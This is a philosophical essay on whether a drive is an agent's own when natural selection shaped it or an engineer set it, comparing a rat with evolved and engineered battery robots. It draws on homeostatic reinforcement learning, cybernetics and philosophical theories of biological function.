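# Designed and Evolved Drives: Does a Need's Origin Make It the Agent's Own?

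## What a drive is, and four ways it can be an agent's own

A drive is an internal state that pushes an animal or machine towards certain behaviour, and pushes harder the further some internal quantity strays from the value its regulating system acts to keep. Hunger is the usual example. When a rat's blood glucose falls, the rat looks for food, and the urge fades after a meal. Roboticists build the same arrangement into machines. For example, a robot can measure its battery charge, and its controller favours a trip to the charger more strongly as the charge falls.

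Natural selection shaped the rat's drive over millions of years, while an engineer typed the robot's into a settings file. The rat's hunger may therefore seem to be its own, and the robot's "hunger" only an expression of what the engineer wanted. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have debated versions of this conclusion since the 1940s, when researchers in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in animals and machines) began to describe both kinds of drive in the same terms.

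### Set-points, drives and needs

A *set-point* is the value that a regulating system acts to keep or restore. A thermostat's set-point is the temperature on the dial. A rat has a set-point for blood glucose, which insulin lowers and glucagon raises. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called quantities like blood glucose, on which an organism's survival depends, *essential variables*.

Physiologists dispute whether a rat has a set-point in the way a thermostat does. Some prefer to speak of a "settling point", the level at which opposing processes happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, answer that the choice makes no difference to the mathematics, because one can write an energy function for such a system whose lowest point is the settling point, and that function does everything a drive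 does. This seems right for predicting behaviour, but a physical difference remains. The robot's set-point is stored at one address in memory, where an engineer can read and overwrite it, while the rat's may not be stored in any particular place.

A *need* is something an agent must have to avoid failing, breaking down or dying, whether or not it has a drive to get it. Others use the word differently. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, recount that Clark Hull, the psychologist behind the drive-reduction theory of the 1940s, used it for the deviation from the optimum itself. Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, use it for any internal state that the robot seeks to reach or hold, and the designer picks those states. An engineer can therefore create a need in their sense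 by specifying it, but not in the stricter sense, since a robot that runs on electricity needs charge whatever its designer specifies.

An agent can have a need without a matching drive, and it can be driven toward something that meets no need. A robot with worn bearings needs oil, but if no sensor tracks the wear, it has no drive to get any. By contrast, animals will work for saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin attribute this to a mistaken estimate, in which the sweet taste leads the brain to expect a fall in drive that never happens. They rely on a 1969 experiment by the ethologist David McFarland, who taught thirsty animals to work a key for water by mouth and then switched the supply to a new key. Animals that still got water by mouth started using the new key, but those that got the same amount directly into the stomach did not. Water delivered to the stomach does satisfy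 thirst, though. When McFarland combined the two routes, the point at which animals stopped depended only on the total. This evidence suggests that animals are motivated by a sensory estimate of the benefit, which usually tracks the need but is sometimes wrong.

### From set-point to reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the standard theory, as Yoshida and colleagues point out, the designer of the model decides beforehand what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin wanted a theory in which the agent's own bodily state settles it. Their general formula covers many variables at once (glucose, temperature, water), but the simplest version has one. Write *h* for the present level, *s* for the set-point and *k* for the amount that some event adds to *h*. Then

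drive: D(h) = (s − h)²

reward: r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Drive is the squared distance from the set-point, and reward is the fall in drive. A robot with its battery at 40 per cent and a set-point of 60 per cent has a drive of 20², or 400. Charging to 50 per cent lowers the drive to 10², or 100, so the reward is 300. If the set-point were 30 per cent instead, the same charging would raise the drive from 100 to 400 and the reward would be −300, even though the battery, the charger and the electricity were the same.

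| Charging | Reward if the set-point is 60 | Reward if the set-point is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| from 20 to 30 | 700 | 100 |
| from 40 to 50 | 300 | −300 |
| from 50 to 60 | 100 | −500 |
| from 60 to 70 | −100 | −700 |

With the set-point at 60, the same ten points of charge are worth more to a robot with a lower battery, as food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Charging past the set-point has negative value.

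The set-point governs whole plans as well as single steps. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an agent discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones, then the plan that collects the most discounted reward on the way to the set-point is also the plan with the smallest discounted total of drive. Suppose each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. A robot that starts at 40 with a set-point of 60 and charges at once, ten points at a time, collects 300 + 0.9 × 100 = 390. If it idles for one step first, it collects only 0.9 × 300 + 0.81 × 100 = 351. Without discounting, both plans earn 400, and the robot has no reason to hurry. So an agent that learns well by this rule arranges its behaviour around a set-point it did not choose.

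Whoever determines the set-point therefore determines what the agent will learn to pursue, which can differ from what it needs. With a set-point of 2, the robot would learn to leave the charger alone and keep its battery nearly flat, because that would earn it the most reward available.

A bonus added to the reward can have the same effect as raising a set-point. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus *T* to the reward, and they show that this is algebraically the same as raising the set-point by T/2k. If the robot gets a bonus of 200 for every ten-point charge, it will behave as though its set-point were 70, though the stored value is still 60. In their simulation, an animal with access to such food settles above its original set-point, as people surrounded by fat and sugar may do.

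The need to keep an agent viable limits a designer's choice of set-point but does not settle it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write that such parameters are "not arbitrarily defined", because the agent's viability depends on them. This is partly true of a physical robot, whose battery is flat at zero whatever the designer thinks, but the robot might run well with a set-point of either 50 or 75. The constraint is weaker still in their simulations, where they chose both the energy target, 0, and the limits of viability, ending the run when an agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1.

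### A rat and two robots

Three agents will serve to test what origin contributes.

The rat got its glucose set-point from natural selection. Rats vary in the blood glucose level their bodies maintain, and this variation is heritable. Rats whose glucose falls too low or runs too high tend to leave fewer young, so over many generations the set-points that left more descendants became the common ones. Nobody chose this result, and no rat was aiming at it. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set-point as a free parameter that an evolutionary process tunes.

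The engineered robot has a battery set-point of 60 because an engineer typed in 60. In this kind of design, as Romero and colleagues describe it, the designer picks a sensor that can measure the distance from the desired state and writes the function that turns that distance into drive. The robot has to learn how to satisfy the drive. It may learn that plugging into a wall socket reduces the drive in one building, and it may have to learn something different elsewhere.

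The evolved robot has the same chassis, battery, sensors and software, and its set-point is also 60, but an experimenter got that number by artificial evolution instead of typing it in. Artificial evolution means repeatedly copying, randomly varying and selecting simulated agents or robot controllers. She might begin with a hundred simulated robots whose set-points lie anywhere between 0 and 100 and let each run for a simulated week. She then scores them with a *fitness function*, a formula she wrote for choosing which ones to copy, such as one that counts hours of work done. She copies the best twenty with small random changes, and repeats. Robots with a set-point of 10 get stranded far from the charger, while those with a set-point of 95 hardly leave it. After enough generations the survivors cluster near 60, and she loads one into a real machine. In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, the philosopher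 Boden (1993) gives the two usual sources of variation: mutation, which alters a single rule, and crossover, which joins part of one rule to part of another. Selection is normally automatic, though Boden also describes a program by the computer artist Karl Sims in which a person looks at twenty images on a screen and picks the ones to breed from.

The two robots differ only in how each came to have the 60, so if someone swapped them overnight, no inspection of the hardware or test of behaviour would reveal it.

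### Four senses of "own"

To call a drive an agent's own can mean at least four things.

A drive can be an agent's own in the sense that it is *part of the agent*. Both robots meet this condition because they carry their set-point and drive function on board. A warehouse cart that goes to charge only when a central computer orders it to does not. This sense presupposes that the agent is a unit for the drive to be part of. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two simulated creatures whose small neural networks had evolved in the same environment and were equally fit. One network only passed signals forward, while the elements of the other constrained each other. Albantakis argues that only the integrated network forms a causally autonomous entity, and that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what the system is rather than on what it does. Not everyone will accept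 integration as the test. If integration is the right test, an evolved origin is not enough to make a goal the system's own, since both creatures had evolved. The test must also give the same result for the engineered robot and the evolved robot, because they are physically the same.

A drive may instead *serve the agent*, meaning that it promotes the agent's interests. Romero and colleagues list drives for energy and for preserving the robot's physical integrity alongside drives for whatever task the robot is built to do. The energy drive keeps the robot running. A drive to collect trash serves the owner of the building, and would still serve her even if it wore the robot out. Even the energy drive is a mixed case, since the owner wants a working robot, and one may doubt that a machine has interests at all. The rat's case is not simple either. Keramati and Gutkin remark that survival may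 itself be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. A drive that gets a mother rat killed defending her pups serves her genes, but serves her only in a stretched sense.

Some drives are *produced by the agent's activity*. One of Boden's three dimensions of autonomy is how far an agent's controlling mechanisms are self-generated rather than externally imposed, which she insists is a matter of degree. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set-point which shifts with experience could explain drug tolerance, because the user's past doses raise the level that the body then defends. The addict has produced this drive, though it plainly fails to serve him. A robot could do something similar with a rule that raised its set-point by five whenever its battery ran flat, but someone would have had to supply the rule. Organisms have a stronger claim to produce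 their own drives, because they grow the organs that do the regulating, whereas neither robot built its own battery sensor. The essay *What am I for?* describes a picture, going back to Kant, of the organism as both cause and effect of itself.

Finally, an agent may *endorse* a drive, meaning that it reflects on the drive and would keep it. A smoker who longs to be rid of his craving does not endorse it, even though it is part of him and his own smoking produced it. Boden's remaining test of autonomy in behaviour of this kind is whether an individual can reflect on its inner mechanisms and selectively change them. The robots have only a stored number and a subtraction, so they cannot reflect on their drives. Few people would say that a rat reflects on its glucose level either, so the animal has no advantage over the machines in this sense.

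### The parity question

The engineer's choice is external to the robot because she is not part of it, she decided before it was switched on, and it had no say. The selection that fixed the rat's set-point was external in the same ways. Famine, cold and predators determined which of its ancestors survived to breed before it was born, they were not part of the rat, and no rat had a say. So why should the engineer's choice count as more external?

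Many writers think a drive's origin matters to whether it is the agent's own. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that organisms act on their own behalf, whereas an algorithm always acts on behalf of the person or organisation that gives it its objectives. It says the autonomy of even the best large language model (a program trained to continue text) is "predetermined externally". But it also accepts that an organism's behaviour often comes from simple mechanisms that evolved by natural selection. Those mechanisms existed before the organism did, so external predetermination cannot be what separates organisms from algorithms. The paper therefore needs its other premise, that an organism is a living system that has to act to stay alive. That premise is about what the agent is now, regardless of where its drives came from.

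*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) takes a drive's origin itself to matter. It contends that a designed system's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, has an ambiguous location, belonging to the environment as well as to the agent. It says the situation is less clear for programs that people evolve artificially. But both battery robots store the 60 in memory, so its location is not ambiguous. If one robot's 60 belongs partly to the environment, that can only be because of who put it there, and whether that matters is the point at issue.

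Someone who accepts the parity could conclude that both the robot's drive and the rat's are their own, or that neither is. Someone who rejects it has to find a difference other than coming from outside, which both drives share. One possible difference is that the engineer had a purpose in mind and selection had none. Another is that selection may give the rat's parts their functions in the first place, as some philosophers of biology hold, rather than impose a purpose on the rat. These replies lead to different conclusions about the evolved robot. Its set-point has a history of selection, with ancestors that ran flat or kept going because of their settings. Nobody intended the number 60, but somebody did intend the scoring formula that made 60 win.

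## 1943 to 1972: feedback machines and the question of whose purpose they serve

Comparing the rat with the robot requires a description that fits both, and researchers first worked one out during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell could reach it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the field's founding essay, which Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, to this work.

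### Purpose as behaviour directed to a goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving its internal structure aside. Behaviour is *active* when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is *purposeful* when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. Within the purposeful class they mark off a narrower one, which they call *teleological*, where negative feedback controls the behaviour. Here the object keeps receiving signals about how far it is from the goal, and these signals correct its course. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for the frog's eyes to guide it. (They add, a little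 inconsistently, that one may consider all purposeful behaviour to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal has to direct it at some time.)

Their most striking evidence that the scheme fits nerves as well as machinery came from patients with a diseased cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. A machine that steers towards a moving light swings in the same way if it over-corrects, and eventually misses the light.

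On this account, a designer's purpose does not make a machine purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement has no final condition, so its behaviour is not purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues call machines such as a torpedo that steers towards its target "intrinsically purposeful", and their test does not depend on where the goal came from. They are equally unconcerned with the origin of animals, remarking that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born of a cat or synthesised in a laboratory.

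The rat and both battery robots easily meet the definition, since each acts to close a gap between a present level and a set-point. But so does a robot with a set-point of 2, which keeps its battery nearly flat. The torpedo also meets it, even though it reaches its goal by blowing itself up. The definition identifies the state a thing's behaviour tends towards, but not whether reaching that state does the thing any good.

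It also relies on the words "may be interpreted", which Rosenblueth and colleagues concede are vague. They argue in defence that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. When someone decides to drink, she selects the goal of getting the glass to her mouth, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. That may be right about people, but the torpedo doesn't select a goal, so the defence applies to it only by analogy.

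### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to explain how a nervous system that works mechanically can come to behave usefully. He would not explain an action by its later benefit to the animal, because that would be circular. His recurring example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the flames, dab at them or stalk them. The adult cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer as the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal.

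In Ashby's view, the animal changes in how well it protects its essential variables, each of which has limits. Blood glucose, for example, should not fall below about 0.06 per cent, or the tissues starve, and should not rise above about 0.18 per cent. Adrenaline, appetite, insulin, uptake by muscle and skin, and excretion by the kidneys all push it back into that range. Ashby's limits define a range instead of a single value, but they function as a set-point. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. The cat's behaviour does this for skin temperature, but the kitten's does not.

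The body's inborn mechanisms are already suited to this end. Learned behaviour is harder to explain, because the kitten has to arrive at the right response without its genes specifying it. Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, to show how this could happen.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends out a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre. This current feeds coils that push the other units' magnets and can also push the unit's own. Two settings on each connection control the direction and strength of the push. With some combinations of settings, the magnets return to the centre whenever someone displaces them. With others, a small push makes the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

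Ashby then added a stepping switch to each unit, with 25 positions, each giving different settings. When a magnet strays to about 45 degrees, the current becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the switch moves to its next position. If the new settings also produce a runaway, the switch moves again. It stops when the magnets come back within the limit, and those settings stay until something upsets them. Four switches with 25 positions each allow 390,625 combinations.

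In one run Ashby used a single unit and reversed a connection by hand, which made a stable arrangement unstable. The magnet swung too far, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before a fourth succeeded. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable* and compared it with an autopilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable one would make the roll worse only until it reached its limit, and would then try other settings.

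Ashby writes that naming an animal's species fixes which variables are essential and what their limits are. He put the number of human genes at about 50,000 (the modern count is nearer 20,000) against 10,000 million neurons, and concluded that genes cannot specify every connection. He thought they could specify a few general rules, including the essential variables and the thresholds at which behaviour starts to change. Natural selection could have assembled this arrangement one mutation at a time, as long as each addition took effect before an essential variable passed its limit. Ashby repeats the idea in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), writing that selection favours gene-patterns that get a regulator, "in whatever way", between the essential variables and whatever disturbs them. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 5* (2019) reproduces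 the passage.

Ashby presents the homeostat's 45-degree limit as a fact about the circuit, since the relay closes at roughly that angle. But he built the circuit, so he plays the role that heredity plays in the cat. He took the values for the machine's settings from a published table of random numbers, however, and only those that stopped the runaways lasted. In this respect the homeostat is a forerunner of the evolved robot, whose experimenter wrote the test but did not pick the number that passed it.

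A rat dies if its glucose stays below the floor, whereas the homeostat needs nothing that depends on keeping its magnets within 45 degrees. It has something like a set-point, but no need that the set-point serves. The battery robot is closer to the rat in this respect, because it stops working without charge.

Ashby also shows how easily an outsider can redirect such a system. Suppose a machine keeps an internal reading between 0 and 10, and the reading is five times some outside quantity, minus 20. The machine will hold that quantity between 4 and 6. If someone changes the conversion to five times the quantity, plus 5, the machine will hold it between −1 and 1, with the same limits on its reading. An engineer could do this to the battery robot by making its charge sensor read ten points too high. The robot would then settle at 50, though its stored set-point was still 60.

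In another experiment Ashby acted as the trainer. He wanted magnet 2 to move the opposite way whenever he pushed magnet 1. Each time it moved the same way, he forced magnet 3 past its limit, which made the switches step. After two such "punishments" magnet 2 moved as he wanted, and it continued to do so in later tests. He describes in the same terms how a house-dog learns to stay off the chairs. The dog inherited its aversion to pain, yet staying off the chairs suits the trainer. So the source of a system's limits does not settle whose purpose its behaviour serves.

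### Jonas: carrying out a purpose and having one

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the 1943 definition in his 1953 essay *A Critique of Cybernetics*, reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He argued that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had confused carrying out a purpose with having one. A torpedo, for example, carries out a purpose that belongs to the people who built and fired it.

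The objection needs an account of what it takes to have a purpose, and Jonas gives one in two steps. He grants that the torpedo couples a sensor to a motor, much as an animal couples perception to movement, but he argues that appetite or desire joins the two in an animal. A fox that smells a rabbit will chase it if hungry and may not bother if it has just eaten. This step alone does not exclude the battery robot, because the robot's drive is the sort of intermediate state that the torpedo lacks, and it too responds differently to a charger when its battery is low.

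Jonas further argues that appetite rests on metabolism. An organism exists only as long as it keeps replacing its own material by exchange with its surroundings, so it has a stake in what happens to it. A machine exists whether or not it is running. On this view, the robot's charge matters to its working and to its owner, but a robot with a flat battery can be fully restored, whereas a starved rat is dead.

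Jonas's objection depends on what the machine is rather than where its goal came from, although his remark about the torpedo seems to concern origin because it traces the purpose to other people. A torpedo assembled by a freak accident in a scrapyard would carry out nobody's purpose, and by Jonas's argument it would still have none of its own, because it would have no metabolism to keep going. The cat synthesised in a laboratory would have to eat to go on existing, so it would have purposes of its own, whoever made it and for whatever reason. The torpedo's origin explains only whose purpose it serves. For the same reason, Jonas must give the engineered and the evolved robot the same verdict, and natural selection's part in fixing the rat's glucose level doesn't count against the rat having purposes of its own.

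Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reports that the continental critics of cybernetics in the mid-twentieth century thought a goal must have its origin in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. This summary leaves "origin" ambiguous. If it means historical source, the rat fails the test along with the robot, but the rat may pass if it means that the goal belongs to something the agent is now doing. Nahas contrasts a knife, which gets its purpose from its maker or user, with an organism, which directs itself towards growth, reproduction and survival by its own activity. This contrast describes the knife by its history and the organism by its present activity, so it does not show that history is what distinguishes them.

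Jonas's appeal to metabolism is open to two objections. First, bacterial spores and dried tardigrades (tiny animals that survive drought by shutting down) can go for years with little or no detectable metabolism and then revive. Jonas could answer that metabolism built the structure that lasts through the pause, but this weakens the claim that an organism exists only by keeping going. Second, a stake in staying alive fits the rat's hunger well, but not a mother rat's drive to defend her pups at the cost of her life. Ashby faced the same difficulty and set reproduction aside when he measured adaptation by survival. Even so, Jonas identified a difference between rat and robot that does not depend on their histories, and since 1999 other philosophers have developed it into the view that only self-maintaining systems have purposes of their own.

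### Dreyfus: needs that nobody can state beforehand

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, drew the line differently, arguing in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computer programs have goals, whereas people have needs. A programmer has to state a goal in advance, in terms definite enough for the program to check whether it has reached it. Human needs, Dreyfus says, often can't be specified in advance. Someone feels restless without knowing what is missing, tries various things, and recognises what she needed only when something satisfies her. Afterwards it seems to her that she needed this all along, but the need had no definite object before then. Dreyfus, who took this account from the philosopher Samuel Todes, gives the example of a man who falls in love with a particular woman, though he did not need that particular woman before he met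 her.

This is partly true of love, and perhaps of choosing a career, but it is less convincing for hunger. A person with low blood sugar may feel shaky and irritable and realise only after lunch that she needed to eat, but her glucose was already too low. Her recognising the need late does not show that it was indefinite until then.

The rat's target glucose level is fixed in advance, just as the robot's target of 60 is, yet the rat's hunger reflects a real need if anything does. So being fixed in advance cannot be what prevents the robot's target from reflecting a real need.

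Dreyfus could reply that he was writing about people, but then his argument separates people from everything else and groups the rat with the robot. He could also object that a program stores its goal as an explicit description to check against, while a rat may hold no such description. That is a fair point about the digital computers of 1972, and it would apply to the battery robot's stored 60. It would not apply to the homeostat, which contains no description of its goal, only a relay that closes when the current is strong enough.

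The homeostat even shows a limited form of the discovery that Dreyfus describes. Nothing in it specifies beforehand which switch positions will end a runaway, and a position counts as right only once it has worked. Ashby tested this with a complication no one had thought of when he built the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings that restored stability. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. Similarly, Ashby's cat inherits limits for its skin temperature and has to learn where to sit to stay within them.

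In the homeostat and the cat, however, what counts as success stays the same throughout, but what would satisfy Dreyfus's lover changes when he meets the woman he loves. A person can acquire a need this way through living, and this is one of the stronger senses in which a need might be her own. Neither battery robot can do this, and a rat can do it only within narrow bounds, if at all.

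## 1973 to 1996: functions that come from a history of selection

Jonas asked what it takes for a thing to have purposes. In the 1970s philosophers of science took up the narrower question of what makes a part or process *for* something. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but biologists hold that it is for pumping, not for making noise. If the right account of this covered the rat's glucose set-point but not the robot's battery set-point, that would be a reason, independent of metabolism, to treat the two drives differently.

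### Wright's two conditions

Most later accounts start from a 1973 article by the American philosopher Larry Wright. He proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and blood circulates because hearts are there. The second condition excludes cases like oxygen, which is in the bloodstream because it binds to haemoglobin. Binding is intuitively not the oxygen's function, and it fails the second condition because it is how oxygen gets into the blood, not a consequence of oxygen's being there.

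The first condition seems to require backwards causation, since a heart has to exist before it can pump anything. Garson discusses this puzzle using zebras, which may have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. In that case, a living zebra has stripes because of what its ancestors' stripes did, not what its own do. Flies bit earlier striped zebras less, and those zebras left more foals, which inherited the stripes.

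Wright meant the formula to cover deliberate choice too, so the rat and both robots seem to satisfy it. Rats have their glucose set-point because it kept earlier rats alive. The evolved robot has its setting of 60 because robots with settings near 60 got more work done, and the engineered robot has the same setting because the engineer expected it to keep the robot running. The engineered robot fits least well. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that, at most, a part is in an artefact because the designer believed it would do the job, whether or not that belief was true.

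In 1976 Christopher Boorse showed that Wright's conditions are too weak. In one example, a laboratory hose springs a leak, and the escaping chlorine knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and it releases gas because it is there, so by Wright's conditions releasing gas is the leak's function. A robot could have the same problem. Suppose a fault changes its battery set-point to 2 per cent, and the robot installs corrections only when its battery is above 20 per cent. The wrong setting keeps the battery low, which prevents the robot from installing the correction, so by Wright's conditions the setting's function is to keep the battery low.

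One repair is to require competition. Mitchell (1987), in *"Why" Functions*, holds that a function can explain why a thing is there if selection picked it from a variety of options. The leaking hose doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody compared it with sound hoses and kept it for its leak. But different glucose set-points did compete under natural selection, the experimenter's program compared different battery set-points, and the engineer presumably considered several numbers before she typed one.

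### Cummins: what a part contributes now

Cummins thought the debate had started from the mistaken assumption that a part's function explains why the part is there. In his view, it helps to explain how a larger system does something. An assembly line can produce cars because each station does one task and the tasks come in the right order. A station's function is its task in this explanation. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes.

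On this view, a part's history does not matter to its function. Cummins imagines a sundial in a ruined building. Its upright turns out to be a stone fragment that fell by accident into an old mosaic, but local people have told the time by it for centuries. Someone who calls it a sundial is right about its function, even though nobody put the stone there to cast a shadow.

According to *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, Cummins rejects the reply that hearts differ from the stone because natural selection connects what hearts do with their being there. He argues that an animal has its organs because its genes carry a plan for them, and selection only removes animals with worse plans. So selection explains why most rats have a good glucose set-point, but not why this rat has hers. By the same reasoning, random variation produced the evolved robot's 60, and selection only deleted robots with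 other numbers. But selection helped produce the 60 as well as keep it. By removing the robots set to 10 and 95, the program made room for more copies of 57 and 62, and small changes to these were much more likely to produce a 60.

Cummins's theory must treat the two robots alike, because they are physically the same. But it cannot determine whom their set-point is for, because the function depends on which capacity one wants to explain. The set-point of 60 has the function of keeping the robot from getting stranded if we are explaining how it keeps running, and of keeping a cleaner available if we are explaining how a cleaning company gets the floors done by seven. Both analyses are correct, and the theory does not rank one above the other.

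### Millikan: direct and derived functions

Ruth Millikan objected that a theory like Cummins's cannot handle things that don't work. Cummins holds that if something's function is to pump, it must be able to pump. But a diseased heart is still for pumping, and a can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) treats the possibility of failure as the mark of purpose. Millikan asks why a defective item is subject to a standard it fails to meet. Resemblance to working items isn't enough, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar.

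Appealing to what a thing does under normal conditions does not help either, Millikan argues, because history determines which conditions are normal. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not underwater. Being underwater is normal for sharks and abnormal for mice, and explaining why requires mentioning the conditions earlier mice were in when their dispositions helped them survive.

Millikan's definition, first published in a 1984 book, has two branches. An item has a *direct* proper function if it is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that did something, and it exists because they did it. The rat's glucose regulation has a direct function because it descends from mechanisms that kept earlier rats' glucose in range. An item has a *derived* proper function if it comes from a device whose function is to get something done by producing items like it. Her example is a chameleon.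 The mechanism that colours its skin has the direct function of matching the skin to the background. On a carpet with a pattern that no chameleon has met before, the skin may take on a pattern that has never existed. The new pattern has no ancestors, but it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon on that carpet, because the mechanism does its job by producing such patterns.

The engineered robot's 60 gets its function in a similar way. Natural selection gave people mechanisms for forming intentions and acting on them. Millikan argues that an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. On this view, the engineer's intention to stop the robot going flat has the function of stopping it going flat, which it does through the number she types. The 60 therefore has a function that traces back to natural selection through her intention.

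Derived functions can fail too. Suppose the engineer meant to type 62 but typed 2. According to Cummins, the 2 does not have the function of keeping the robot charged, because it can't do that. According to Millikan, it has that function but fails to perform it. If the engineer had typed 2 on purpose, to find out what a nearly flat battery does to the motors, the same 2 would be performing its function. Similarly, if a mutation gives a rat a glucose set-point that is too low, its regulation is defective because it descends from mechanisms that held a higher level.

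The evolved robot's set-point of 60 is a copy of numbers that kept earlier robots working, but those robots were simulated, and their set-points regulated a variable in a program. Millikan requires that an item's ancestors actually performed its function, and none of these ancestors ever charged a battery. Strictly, then, the 60 inherited only the function of maintaining a simulated quantity. It has the function of keeping a real battery charged because the experimenter loaded it into a real robot for that purpose. If she had bred real robots instead, the 60 would have had this function directly.

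### Neander, Godfrey-Smith and Kitcher

Boorse and others had objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection, so natural selection can't be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that she is not analysing what the word means. Her definition is like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which is correct even though people talked about water for a long time without it.

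In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) thinks that Millikan was wrong to give up on analysing the concept. In her view, the theory describes the concept that modern biologists use. Her definition, as quoted by Buller, is that a part's proper function is what parts of its type did to contribute to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their reproductive success, counting their effects on relatives), where this caused natural selection to favour the genes responsible. The rat's set-point satisfies the definition. Neither robot's set-point does, but this shows little about robots, because Neander was describing how biologists talk about organisms.

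A trait can lose a function that it gained through selection. Selection favoured the wings of penguins' ancestors for flying, but penguins' wings are now for swimming. Peter Godfrey-Smith, an Australian philosopher of biology, proposed in 1994 that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has *recently* maintained it. On this account, a drive can lose its function while working as before. In a laboratory colony with food always available and technicians to treat the sick, a rat with a poor glucose set-point might have as many young as any other. After enough generations, selection would no longer be maintaining the set-point, and the rats' hunger would have lost its function, though it would still lead them to eat.

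The evolved robot's setting of 60 was maintained by recent selection. Late in the run, mutation was still producing robots with settings of 20 and 95, and the program was still removing them. One difficulty for this theory is that selection needs variation. If no mutation affected the heart for a long time, there would be no recent selection for pumping, yet it would be odd to conclude that hearts were no longer for pumping.

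In 1993 Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher of science, proposed a single account of function for organisms and artefacts. He wrote that "the function of S is what S is designed to do" (quoted in Nanay, *Artifact Categorization and the Modal*), and held that design can come from either someone's intentions or natural selection. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, reports that Goblot, a French philosopher, was already arguing at the start of the twentieth century that functions come from selection, and that selection includes intelligent design.

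Kitcher illustrates his view with someone who accidentally drops a small screw into a machine they are building. The screw lodges between two parts and makes a connection that the machine depends on. The builder has no intentions about the screw, but its function is to make the connection, because the builder intends the machine to work and the screw is part of how it works. The evolved robot's 60 is much like the screw. The experimenter intended to get a robot that works long hours and had no intention about the number 60, but the 60 is part of how the robot works long hours.

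| Account | The rat's glucose set-point | The engineered robot's 60 | The evolved robot's 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Has a function | Has one, if the engineer's expectation counts as the reason it is there | Has a function |
| Cummins | Depends on the capacity one is explaining | Depends on the capacity one is explaining | Same as the engineered robot |
| Millikan | Direct function | Derived function, by way of the engineer's intention | Direct for simulated charge, derived for real charge |
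| Neander | Has a function | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Godfrey-Smith's 1994 account | Has a function while selection maintains it | Outside the definition | Has one if artificial selection counts, until that selection stops |
| Kitcher | Design by natural selection | Design by intention | Design by intention, as with the screw, and by selection if artificial selection counts |

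Only Neander's and Godfrey-Smith's definitions separate the rat from the engineered robot, and they do so because they are about organisms. A reader can also accept more than one definition. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith resists Kitcher's attempt to unify Wright's and Cummins's kinds of function and accepts both as real and distinct. That seems right, since why a part is there and what it contributes are different questions.

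### What hunger is a desire for

*Teleosemantics* is the view that what an internal state represents depends on what the state is for. Any theory of representation has to explain how a representation can be wrong. Garson's *Function and Teleology* describes the proposal that misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction, in which a sign fails to perform its function. In the usual teleosemantic account of desire, a desire is for whatever it has the function of bringing about.

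The idea that functions come from a history of selection is hard to apply to hunger. Hunger makes a rat look for food, the food raises its glucose, enough glucose keeps it alive, and rats that stay alive have young. So hunger might be a desire for food, glucose, survival or descendants. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that if a late effect in such a chain gives an advantage, so does the earlier effect that leads to it, and that choosing one as *the* function is partly a matter of convention.

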